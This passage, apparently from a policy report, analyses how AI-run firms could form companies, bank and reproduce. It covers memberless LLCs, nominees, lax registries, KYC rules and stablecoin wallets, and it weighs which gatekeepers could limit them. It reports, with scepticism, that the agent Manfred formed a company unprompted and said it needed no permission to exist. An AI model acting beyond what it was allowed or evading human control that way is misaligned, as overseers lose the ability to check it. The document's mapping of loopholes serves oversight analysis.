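LoPucki's own survey found more obstacles outside the United States. It covered eight places: the Cayman Islands, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, the UK, China, Germany, Japan, India and Switzerland. All eight required a company to have an owner from the start, though the owner could be another company. Six required at least one human in a named post, such as director. LoPucki thinks most of these people would follow instructions, since the owner could usually dismiss them at will.

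That may be true, but a director who can be fined or jailed has a reason to ask questions, and the firm must find such a person for each new company or persuade one person to serve many. Requiring a human director therefore makes reproduction harder even if the director makes no decisions. The first part of the argument is plausible for Delaware but much weaker for countries that require a human director.

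This dispute hardly matters for AI-run firms with human owners, because in both Delaware and Britain those owners can lawfully follow an AI agent's advice on every daily decision.

#### Moving to another legal system

A company's place of registration usually determines which law governs its formation, its management and what it must disclose. LoPucki describes four ways to change it. A company can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere and dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or convert into one. The fourth way, which Delaware and Nevada allow, is for a company from outside the United States to become a local company while continuing to exist at home, so that it can later drop either registration. Six of the eight places in the survey allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed none.

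A company can change where it is legally registered without moving its business. Delaware charges $220 to convert an outside company into an LLC, and the law treats the LLC as the same entity as the original company. A firm that expected a new rule in one state could register elsewhere before the rule took effect.

The best reply is that when a firm re-registers elsewhere, its premises, stock and often its money stay where they were. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize local assets and that a US state can set conditions for outside companies doing business there, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. San Francisco would still have power over a gift shop on Union Street if its owner re-registered it in Nevada. Re-registering lets a firm escape rules on forming and running companies, but rules on trading, hiring or renting still apply.

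LoPucki argues that governments have mostly chosen to defer to the place of registration. Legislatures could change that practice for a specific purpose, but the new rule would be harder to enforce against an online firm, whose only local assets might be payments on their way to an account abroad.

#### What governments know about who controls a company

LoPucki found that Delaware's registry typically named the person who formed a corporation, its registered agent and perhaps one director or officer, and gave its business address. None of the people named had to know who the beneficial owner was. Shareholder lists are of limited help, because a company's shareholders may themselves be companies in other countries.

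This part was accurate for Delaware in 2018 and still is for its registry, but it was never as accurate elsewhere. In most of the eight places in LoPucki's survey, the government could see shareholders' names, and the UK already published the names of people with significant control over companies.

LoPucki was too pessimistic about whether the United States could pass a disclosure law, but his doubts that such a law would last were more accurate. The article quotes an estimate that the 2016 version of the bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed a later version at the start of 2021, but a 2025 rule exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

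LoPucki expected disclosure to force an algorithmic entity either to admit that it had no human owner or to lie, in which case investigators could question the supposed owner. A firm like Andon Market could name its human owners, although the records might show that one person owned forty such companies.

#### Competition for registrations

LoPucki expected governments to leave the problem unfixed, because they earn money from registering companies and founders can register almost anywhere. Fees and taxes on companies made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that imposed demanding checks would lose customers to one that did not, so LoPucki expected competition to end in almost no regulation. Bayern adds that a single permissive state would be enough for algorithm-run LLCs, because other states defer to the law of the state of formation on internal management.

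Recent price rises show that competition between registries leaves them some room to raise fees. The British fee for an online application was £12 until May 2024, when it rose to £50, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*. It has since doubled to £100, and ICAEW's *Significant hikes to Companies House fees in 2026* (2025) links the latest rise to the cost of the registry's enhanced role. Delaware raised its annual LLC tax by a third in 2026. Still, a founder may accept an extra $100 a year far more readily than a requirement to disclose who owns the company, so these rises are only weak evidence that stricter rules would survive competition.

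There is better evidence that registries can tighten their rules together when pressed by someone who does not compete with them for business. Bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, once made ownership almost impossible to trace. Britain abolished them in 2015, and the American disclosure law of 2021 banned companies in every state from issuing them, so no state lost business to another.

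International pressure has worked on smaller places. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks tend to treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. LoPucki ranked the Cayman Islands and a free zone in the United Arab Emirates as the two places most hospitable to algorithmic entities. The task force listed the Cayman Islands in 2021 and the Emirates in 2022. Both strengthened their controls, including those on company ownership, and came off the list in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

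The same pressure has had less effect on the United States. In 2016 the task force called American measures against the misuse of companies inadequate, but it did not put the country on the list. Competition also still works against stricter rules, as the draft Delaware bill on AI-managed companies shows. LoPucki's claim that reform is "virtually impossible" is too strong, but a rule that requires Delaware to act against its own interest probably needs support from Congress.

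One of LoPucki's examples shows how much coordination between jurisdictions matters. Suppose that ten jurisdictions each have a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities, and that an entity has placed a copy of itself in each. On average, one copy survives. If the jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt the ban is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the entity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving somewhere. If they act together or not at all, that chance falls to 10 per cent, although each jurisdiction is no more likely to adopt the ban.

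### Companies formed elsewhere

A strict registry has little effect on how many firms trade in its country if founders can register abroad and still sell to customers in that country. Suppose a British check turned away 80 of 100 AI-run firms that applied, and 72 of those 80 then formed companies abroad and sold to the same British customers. The registry would register 80 fewer firms, but only eight fewer would be trading in Britain.

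Countries commonly allow companies formed elsewhere to do business within their borders. American states generally ask an outside company to register, appoint a local agent and pay a fee, which is $200 for an outside LLC in Delaware. They rarely ask who controls it. California applies some of its own corporate law to outside companies based mainly in the state, but LoPucki points out that those rules mostly concern relations between shareholders and directors, which don't matter in a company controlled by an algorithm.

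In the European Union, companies have a legal right to trade across borders. In the Centros case of 1999, a Danish couple had formed a company in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Denmark refused to register a branch, but the European Court of Justice ruled that it had to register one. The court said countries could still act against fraud, but that choosing the more lenient registry was not fraud in itself. British companies lost this right when the UK left the EU, though companies from one member state can still use it in another.

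Governments can narrow the gap by checking identities when a firm trades in their country as well as when it is formed. The UK, for example, requires identity checks for directors of overseas companies that register a place of business there. That rule would cover an AI-run Delaware LLC that rented a shop in London, but not an online seller with no premises or staff in Britain. Such a seller could serve British customers for years without filing anything at Companies House.

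## The human registrant: who must sign, and attempts to do without a person

Founders who choose a lenient registry still need a human registrant, but company law requires human beings in fewer places than most people would guess. Formation papers usually need the signature of a "person", which in company law normally includes companies.

### Which roles a human must fill

Ohio's rules are typical of American states. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" sign the articles that create an LLC, and the company's statutory agent, as Ohio calls a registered agent, signs an acceptance of the job. A company can do either. Other roles are stricter:

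| Role | Must a human fill it? |
|---|---|
| Signer of a US LLC's formation papers | No, a company can sign |
| Registered agent of a US LLC | No, a company with a local address can serve |
| Member or manager of a US LLC | No, another company can be either |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Yes, although the certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to someone else |
| Responsible party for a US tax number | Yes |
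| First shareholder of a UK private company | No, a company can take the shares |
| Director of a UK private company | At least one must be human, and the others can be companies |
| Person with significant control of a UK company | Usually, but the register can show a parent company instead |

An AI agent can't hold any of these roles, because neither country treats software as a legal person. It can do most of the related work, though. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC, opening its bank account, issuing a company card and sending a first invoice, all in one conversation with Anthropic's AI model. Meow, which provided the bank account, published the post on its site. Meow still requires a passport or driving licence from each person who will control the account, according to its *Business Banking Account for an LLC*.

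An American LLC is usually first strictly required to name a human after it has been formed, when it applies for a tax number. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues these employer identification numbers (EINs), which companies need to hire staff and usually to open a bank account. The application, Form SS-4, must name a "responsible party". *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, explains that this must be a natural person who has a taxpayer number and ultimately controls the company. The IRS will not knowingly accept a company or software in that role. In Britain the requirement applies earlier, because Companies House can't register a private company without a human director.

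### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has tried to design a company that no human owns or controls. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed the idea, and Bayern later set it out in four steps:

1. A human founder forms an LLC in the ordinary way and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides, within any limits the agreement sets.
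3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The LLC, not the software, is the legal person throughout, and its operating agreement gives the software's decisions legal effect. If the software decided to buy a house, the LLC would be the buyer. The software need not be intelligent, because a court only has to be able to verify what it decided. Bayern's examples include a simple online broker of cloud computing. The company would, however, need some way to hire a lawyer, since it would lose by default any lawsuit it failed to answer.

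Letting software determine legal rights has some precedent. According to a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), business owners sometimes agree to divide their earnings by formulas that software calculates and no human fully understands, and courts enforce these agreements. The founder's withdrawal is the unusual part. Nobody inside the company could then change the agreement, although regulators could still fine the company, customers could sue it and the state could ask a court to close it.

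### Whether it would have to dissolve

LoPucki accepted that the construction works and worried about the consequences, but Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, argues that it fails. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he holds that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". The uniform act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, provides that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. On this view, a court would treat a permanently memberless company as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

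Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's working rules, and New York's own rules let an LLC survive for a while after its last member has gone. He argues that the 90-day limit is only a default. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the limit is not among them, so a founder could set a longer limit or remove it. Even a company that had to dissolve would enter a winding-up phase that can last for years, and it could still own property and go to court during that time.

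He also points out that some states already allow memberless companies. Virginia lets founders form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. These laws support his argument less than they seem to, because legislators wrote most of them for shelf companies waiting for a first owner. Minnesota's 90-day limit on having no members applies only after the first member has joined, which suggests that its legislators accepted companies that had no members yet but not companies whose members had all left.

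The argument about defaults is the stronger one, and Bayern is probably right about the text. It is harder to say whether judges would follow the text that far, because courts have yet to face the question. Bayern expects it to reach them late. Suppose that a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that no human controls the owner. Bayern asks what a court would gain by undoing the sale, and which of the neighbours' rights the company had violated. That is a good answer to the neighbours, but a legislature could still require every LLC to have a human member. Bayern accepts that legislators could repeal the provisions he relies on.

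Bayern offers two alternatives for states that insist on members. A founder could form two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then withdraw from both, so that neither ever lacks a member. Or the founder could keep human members but make them powerless. In his most elaborate version of the second approach, a company pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them take a further payment to vote against everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour. Four friends of the project could achieve much the same by agreeing to interfere with the software only if they are unanimous. Keeping the founder as the only member is less secure, since that person could normally rewrite the agreement and take the money.

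If Bayern is right, a memberless LLC could form a second LLC and own it outright, because companies can sign formation papers and be members of LLCs. Each new company would still need a human responsible party to get its own tax number, and in Britain it would need a human director, even if no human owned its parent.

### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that one of its agents, Manfred, had formed a company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said that Manfred had formed the company without direct instruction, and it cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred obtained an EIN through the IRS website in seconds, then opened an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the agent's X account: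 "I do not need permission to exist."

Nearly all of this comes from ClawBank, which announced at the same time that other agents could now form companies through its service. An outsider could check only that an Ohio company with that name exists. None of these accounts reproduces the filing or identifies its signer, the statutory agent or the responsible party named on the tax form.

BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed the founding documents, but its own account of the tax rules makes that hard to believe. Either the tax form names a human, such as ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, and Manfred does not control the company on paper, or the form is inaccurate. Ohio's requirements also cast doubt on the claim, because a "person" had to sign the articles and a statutory agent had to accept the post, and Manfred is not a legal person. The registration may therefore carry a human's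 name, a company's name or a defect that nobody at the registry noticed. The filing might not show who owns Aineko, because Ohio does not require it to name the owners.

ClawBank's wording does not rule out a human registrant. Conder claimed that an agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation, which could be true even if the forms named a human. The company also said that ownership and tax rules still applied where required. Most likely, Manfred filled in and submitted forms that named a human or an existing company, much as in Crawford's walkthrough.

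The claim that the agent acted on its own initiative is also weak. Conder's project had modelled it on Manfred Macx, a character in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, and Aineko is the name of Macx's robot cat. In its manifesto, the agent claimed to have designed "Turing-complete corporate constitutions", or company rules that run like software. An agent with that persona and a tool for forming companies was likely to form one without a direct instruction.

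Manfred was a program belonging to a human-run project, which supplied the software and the means, so this was also not an AI-run firm founding another. Aineko's creation did not yet count as a founding when ClawBank made its announcement, because Aineko had not begun its planned business of trading cryptocurrency.

A listing on ClawHub, a site that offers add-on skills for AI agents, describes a similar service more openly. The agent operates a Wyoming LLC, while a human "sponsor" legally owns it and passes a one-time identity check. The operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. ClawHub's own scan flags the listing as suspicious, so it is poor evidence that the service works as advertised. Still, the division of roles is plausible and probably closer to what happened in Ohio than talk of a company without humans.

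### Verifying identity in Britain

British law now requires many registrants to prove who they are. *Companies House* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains that identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025 for individual directors, individual members of limited liability partnerships and people with significant control. New appointees had to comply at once, and people already in post had to do so over the following 12 months.

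Most people verify their identity online, through a government service that compares their face with the photograph in an identity document. Others go through an accountant, solicitor or formation agent that Companies House has authorised. Each person then receives a personal code, which they use for every company where they hold a role.

When CMS wrote in January 2026, the duty to verify identity had yet to be extended to companies that serve as directors or as members of partnerships, legal entities listed as having significant control, limited partnerships, and the people who file documents. Until the government extends it, a British company owned by another company may have only one verified human behind it, its director. A subsidiary formed by an AI-run firm would fit that description.

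The planned rule on filing, which CMS expected towards the end of 2026, would affect AI agents most directly. Only a company's verified officers or employees, or an authorised provider under anti-money-laundering supervision, could then file on its behalf. An AI agent is none of these, so any form it prepared would have to be filed in the name of a human or a supervised business. Companies House could trace each filing to somebody, although that person might not have read it.

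### Nominees

A nominee is a person who appears as owner or director but acts for someone else. Many nominees work openly and lawfully, such as the local residents foreign businesses hire in countries that require a resident director. Others lend their names to people who want to stay hidden. British law gives a nominee director the same duties as any other director, so a nominee who signs whatever an AI agent prepares can still face a fine, a ban or prosecution if the accounts are false.

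An identity check can't stop a willing nominee, because the nominee is a real person with real documents. The same person can also sign for many companies. Britain sets no general limit on how many companies one person may direct. The IRS issues only one EIN a day for each responsible party, but that still allows hundreds of companies a year.

A nominee who serves many companies can also charge each one less. If a nominee wanted $60,000 a year for the work and risk, 60 companies could pay $1,000 a year each, far less than Andon Market's monthly rent. AI agents could reduce the nominee's work by drafting the accounts and annual filings.

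The risk grows with the number of companies, however. If each company had a 2 per cent chance in a given year of drawing the nominee into an investigation, independently of the others, someone who served 60 of them would have about a 70 per cent chance of facing at least one that year. That might deter a careful person, if investigators pursue nominees and can connect the companies. A British personal code should make the companies easy to connect. In Delaware, whose registry does not ask for owners' names, the same name behind 60 LLCs might never be noticed.

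### State laws against AI personhood

At least four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates Idaho's to 1 July 2022, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota's in 2023 and Utah's in 2024. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

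Tennessee is the fourth state. The Regulatory Review still listed its bill as pending in June, but Orrick's *Tennessee* gives an effective date of 23 April 2026, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*, records it as Public Chapter 781. FastDemocracy's summary says that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or any machine. Orrick says the same of "human being", "life" and "natural person", possibly because the bill was broader when its sponsors filed it.

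Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gave the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives as one reason for the bill. The law does little about such appointments. It may prevent an AI system from holding a post that a statute reserves for a person, but owners in Tennessee can still follow an AI agent's advice, as they can in Delaware. LegiPlex's *HB 0849* notes that "person" still includes corporations, so an AI-run firm can still be a legal person, which is the only legal status it needs. Bayern's construction would also still work, because it relies on the LLC's personhood, not the software's.

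Oklahoma's bill has the same gap. According to BillTrack50, it expressly preserves the status of existing companies. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The state House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by June.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. It would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity and void such appointments. It would also bar them from owning property and make a system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* takes a similar approach. Neither bill was law in mid-2026, and the Ohio bill was still in committee that spring (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

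Supporters and opponents of the Ohio bill have argued mostly about liability. News From The States reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, welcomed the bill because it would prevent companies from blaming their AI agents for damage. TechNet, a trade association whose members include leading AI firms, replied that product liability law already covers negligent design and that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any rules-based software.

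The ban on AI managers would probably be easy to satisfy. It would invalidate an agent's formal title as manager, which Delaware's draft bill would allow, but a human manager could still approve whatever the agent proposes. The bill also would not guarantee a human owner for a company like Bayern's. It says that assets associated with an AI system belong to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but its definition of "person" includes companies, so the responsible person could be the LLC that the software runs.

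## Banks and payment providers: opening and keeping an account

A newly registered company can own stock and sign a lease, but it will struggle to pay for either without a bank account. Card companies pay a shop's takings into an account, landlords and wholesalers usually expect bank transfers, and an employer has to send wages to its staff and payroll tax to the government. A founder could run everything through a personal account, or a parent firm could let its new company use the parent's. Either arrangement weakens the separation between company and owner that made the company worth forming, because a court is more likely to make an owner pay the company's debts if the owner has mixed the company's money with other money.

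An American bank can also generally refuse a lawful business as long as it does not break anti-discrimination laws, whereas Delaware's registry must accept any certificate that meets the legal requirements. President Trump narrowed banks' discretion somewhat in August 2025 with an executive order against "debanking". It covers customers whom banks refuse because of their politics, their religion or, where the bank's objection is political, their lawful business. A bank would probably comply with the order if it turned away AI-run firms because of fraud losses, but it would have a weaker case if it simply disapproved of AI managers.

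### Opening a company account

American KYC rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, writes many of the detailed requirements.

The bank must first identify its customer, which is the company itself. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, it must obtain the company's name, a physical address and a tax number before it opens the account. It must then verify these details within a reasonable time, often from documents such as certified articles of incorporation. If the company is still waiting for its tax number, the bank may open the account after confirming that the company has applied for one. The bank also checks the company's name against government lists of suspected terrorists. These steps must give the bank a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and it needs written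 procedures for refusing, closing or reporting an account when they do not.

Most of this evidence comes from other gatekeepers. The articles prove that a registry accepted a filing, and the tax number proves that the IRS accepted a form. A Delaware certificate does not have to name the owners.

The bank therefore has to ask separately about the people who own and control the company. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets out two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company (at most four people). Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive or managing member. One person can meet both tests.

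If three founders own 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a company, the bank must identify all of them. If five founders own 20 per cent each, none meets the ownership test, and the bank need only identify whichever one controls the company. The ownership test also applies through chains of companies. If two people own an AI-run shop equally and the shop sets up a wholly owned subsidiary, each indirectly owns half of the subsidiary, so its bank must identify both. If a trust holds the shares, the trustee counts as the owner.

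The control test matters more than the ownership test for firms without human owners. A memberless LLC of the kind Bayern proposed would have no owner to name, which the ownership test allows because it covers "each individual, if any". The LLC would still need to name a human in control, and it could not do so truthfully if nobody could overrule the software. Andon Market is an easier case because its founders can overrule or replace Luna, which probably counts as significant responsibility even though Luna makes the daily decisions. The regulation's examples are all job titles that humans hold, and it gives no guidance on companies managed by software.

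Banks mostly rely on companies to say who their owners are. The person opening the account certifies the owners' names to the best of their knowledge, and the bank may accept this unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. The bank must then verify the identity of each person named, and may use a photocopy of a passport or driving licence to do so. This check confirms that the people named are who they claim to be, but not that they own the company, so a willing nominee can pass it.

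Banks can adopt stricter ownership policies than the rules require, according to a copy of FinCEN's guidance on regalert.today. Under the same guidance, a bank that reasonably suspects a customer of evading the checks should consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a report. Without any new law, a bank could therefore ask applicants whether AI agents run the business and how many other companies the same person controls.

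### Rating the risk and watching the payments

The bank must also understand what the account is for, so that it can build a risk profile of the customer. Application forms commonly ask for the type of business and the payments it expects each month. A gift shop might forecast card takings of $10,000, one rent payment and a few transfers to wholesalers, and the bank can later compare the shop's actual payments with that forecast.

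Suppose the shop instead receives $90,000 in its third month and sends most of it within hours to three companies formed the week before. The bank's software would probably flag the payments for an employee to examine. If the employee suspected a crime, the bank would file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, which banks must generally do when the sum is $5,000 or more. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

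An honest owner may have a simple explanation, for example that the three companies are new shops. American regulators addressed this problem in a September 2026 joint statement. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, and may tell them that a closure relates to suspected fraud. The statement did not change the law, but it may encourage banks to ask before they close an account.

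### What FinCEN changed in 2026

Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. FinCEN then issued an order that requires banks to identify owners only when a company opens its first account with the bank, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require a new check. The order took effect on 13 February, according to the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

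The order makes it easier for a firm to grow than to reproduce. A company that opens a second account for a new branch can now avoid another ownership check. If it founds a second company instead, the bank must fully check that company's owners, because the second company is a new customer.

In April FinCEN proposed rewriting the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (Federal Register, 2026), and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Banks would concentrate on higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve on "significant or systemic" failures at banks instead of isolated mistakes. A small AI-run shop with ordinary payments would probably rate as low risk and receive less attention than it does now, unless banks treated management by AI as a risk in itself.

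In August the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reports that banks had hoped to use the resulting database in their own checks. Banks must still collect owners' names themselves, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues note in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Opening a bank account is now one of the few times an American company has to name its owners.

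FinCEN published another proposal on 17 November, with comments due by 19 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), it would make the February relief permanent and confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risks justify it. It would also bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number. That might slightly reduce how many people could serve as a company's named owner. None of the changes FinCEN made or proposed in 2026 would require a bank to find out whether software manages a customer's business.

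### Card processors

A shop that wants to take cards needs another approval. It can apply to a bank that handles card payments, or sign up with a processor such as Stripe or Square, which serves many small businesses under its own agreement with a bank. The federal ownership rule covers banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms, but not most processors. Their partner banks and the card networks require similar checks by contract, so the shop usually has to supply its tax number and its owners' details again.

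Processors also risk losing their own money. When a customer disputes a charge and wins, the processor returns the payment and recovers it from the shop. If a shop takes $40,000 in advance orders and fails before it delivers anything, the processor may have to refund the full amount itself. Processors therefore monitor disputes, delay payments to new shops or hold part of them in reserve, and can close an account at short notice. An AI agent that sold goods it did not have and ignored complaints might lose the ability to take card payments before its bank noticed a problem.

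Processors and their banks also check MATCH, a shared list of merchants that other processors have dropped, often for fraud or too many disputes. Mastercard runs the list and keeps each entry for five years. An entry names the business's principal owners, so an owner cannot easily escape the list by forming a new LLC. Most checks at registries and banks start afresh with each company. MATCH is closer to what a gatekeeper would need to limit a whole line of firms, although it covers only merchants that a processor has already dropped.

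### Checks at founding and checks that continue

A bank knows least about a company when it opens the company's account. A bakery, an AI-run gift shop and a front for fraud can all present the same kinds of documents. Six months later, the bank can see whether the company pays rent, wages and taxes. It can also see money going to a newly formed company with the same owner, which is the best evidence a gatekeeper is likely to get that one firm has founded another. A registry that checked the parent's certificate only once would not have this evidence.

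Ongoing checks may also detect businesses that AI takes over after they have opened an account. If Skyfall AI bought a software company, for instance, the company would normally keep its bank account. The bank must update its customer information when a customer's risk justifies it, and a sudden change in payments could lead it to discover the new owner. The bank would find it harder to notice if an owner kept the company but had an AI agent manage it, because the ownership records would still be correct and the payments might look much the same.

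Banks monitor accounts for signs of crime. A lawful firm that founded another lawful firm every month might attract questions, but it would give a bank little reason to file a report. No federal rule limits how many companies with the same owner may hold accounts. Banks could look for other patterns, such as many young companies with one owner and no payroll, but that search would also pick up property investors.

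Closing a firm's account would limit reproduction more effectively if the bank did it early or also reviewed the accounts of other companies with the same owner. Suppose a firm founds two others in its first year, and its bank closes its account in the fourteenth month. The two new firms have their own accounts, perhaps at different banks, and can keep trading. Refusing the parent an account at the start might have prevented all three. The parent can also apply to another bank, which may not know why the first one closed the account, since suspicion reports are confidential.

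### Forming a company and opening an account in one conversation

The time it took to fill in forms once discouraged people from founding companies they did not need. AI agents can now do much of that work. Meow, an American financial technology company, opened its business accounts to agents in April 2026. On 28 May, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could also form an LLC and open its account in the same conversation.

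Meow is not a bank. Grasshopper Bank and Cross River Bank provide the accounts, and Plaid, a company that verifies identities online, checks the owner's documents. The work divides as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | What the human operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | Collects the details and guides the operator through the process | Choose the type of company, the state and the name, and name the beneficial owner |
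| Signing up | Registers with an email address and retrieves the passcode | Give the agent access to the inbox |
| Proving identity | Sends a link and checks whether the owner has finished | Enter a Social Security number, photograph a driving licence and take a selfie |
| Setting permissions | Receives a key that gives it limited access to the account | Decide which kinds of payment to allow and set limits |
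| Paying | Prepares transfers and card requests | Approve the payments, unless the operator has chosen full autonomy |

Meow's articles conflict on the first step, forming the company. *The One-Prompt Business* (Arvanaghi, 2026), dated 9 June, says fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet" and tells founders to use a separate formation service and expect to wait one to two weeks for a tax number. Eight days later, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) put the whole process at about fifteen minutes for a straightforward Delaware LLC. The earlier article may have been out of date, or the fifteen minutes may not include every wait. The evidence on opening accounts is better. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (Archetype, 2026), a post by a venture fund, describes typing one prompt and doing nothing more until a human had to approve the identity documents.

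Meow deliberately requires a human owner to complete the identity check, which it estimates takes about five minutes. Once the account is open, the agent's key lets it prepare payments but not send them. An agent deceived by a fake invoice could therefore request the payment, but the money would not move until a human approved it. Operators who accept the risks can remove the approval step, and a human then has to take part in founding the company but not in its everyday payments.

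Older banks still emphasise having people present when an account opens. Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* lists who must be there, such as the owner of a one-person business. Meow instead asks for a selfie, which an owner can take anywhere.

#### One company for each agent

Crawford, writing for Meow, argues that anyone running two or more money-making agents should usually give each its own LLC, with a parent company owning all of them. He says this simplifies the accounts, because nobody has to divide shared income and costs between agents. It also means that a customer who sues over one agent's mistake can normally reach only that agent's company. If an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it, it can lose only the money in its own account.

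The last reason, which Crawford considers the most important, is less persuasive than the second. Meow can give several agents separate keys to one account, each with its own limits. An agent with a $500 daily limit can lose at most $500 a day from a shared balance of $100,000, and the operator can revoke its key at once. Separate companies offer some protection against a court award to an injured customer, which account settings cannot. Crawford advises against the arrangement for a single agent, for agents that share one product and customer base, and possibly for companies with venture capital investors.

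He also exaggerates when he claims that the time and cost of forming an LLC "went to zero" on 28 May. At Delaware's current prices, fifty LLCs would cost $25,500 in filing fees and first-year tax. The bank's fifty identity checks would take the owner a little over four hours, but the IRS would give the owner only one tax number a day, so getting all fifty would take at least fifty days.

In Crawford's account the operator decides to found each company, so the companies are not the offspring of an AI-run firm. An agent could take over that decision with little change to the process. It could propose a second company, prepare the application and send its owner a link, and the owner might only have to make a few choices and spend five minutes with a phone. Whether and how often such firms reproduced would then depend largely on how often the owner agreed. The bank would see the same owner on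 every application and could set a limit, but the ownership rule does not require one.

### Stablecoins and self-held wallets

Software can also pay without a bank by using stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with reserves such as government debt. Tokens move on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. To spend them, a user needs a private key, a secret number that proves control of an address on the ledger. The key is stored in a wallet. In a self-held wallet, the user keeps the key and can use the ledger without going through a company.

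Anyone can create such a wallet in seconds without giving a name. A program can too, and ClawBank's agent Manfred reportedly did. To pay a supplier, an agent uses the key to sign an instruction to move, say, 200 tokens from its address to the supplier's. Computers on the network check the signature and the balance, then record the transfer on the ledger, often within seconds. They don't check who holds the key or whether the holder is human.

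A wallet gives the software no legal status and no protection from debts, and a court would look for a person to hold responsible. But an existing company can use a wallet to trade without a bank and to send money to a new company that has not yet opened an account. Identity checks still apply at three points.

Exchanges, which convert tokens into ordinary money, are the most important crypto gatekeepers. Those that serve American customers must register with FinCEN and identify their customers. A gift shop that holds tokens but must pay its rent in dollars needs an exchange or a service like Meow, which supports stablecoin payments alongside bank transfers. The company then goes through much the same identity checks as it would at a bank.

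The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, treats licensed issuers as financial institutions. In June 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed rules for how these issuers identify their customers (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). Such rules would miss most stablecoin holders, who got their tokens from an exchange or another user and have no account with the issuer. But the companies behind the two largest stablecoins, USDC and USDT, can freeze the tokens at a particular address even if the holder has no account, and have done so for the police. An issuer could use that power against an AI-run firm only if somebody had first connected the address to the firm.

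Suppliers are the third, because many refuse stablecoins and some identify their customers for their own reasons, as a landlord does before signing a lease. Andon Market probably could not have opened using only stablecoins, since it needed a lease, builders and staff. A firm that sold software online and bought only computing power and data might be able to, if enough of its suppliers and customers accepted them. Such firms would be the hardest for banks to control, and strict limits on bank accounts would give other AI-run firms a reason to copy them.

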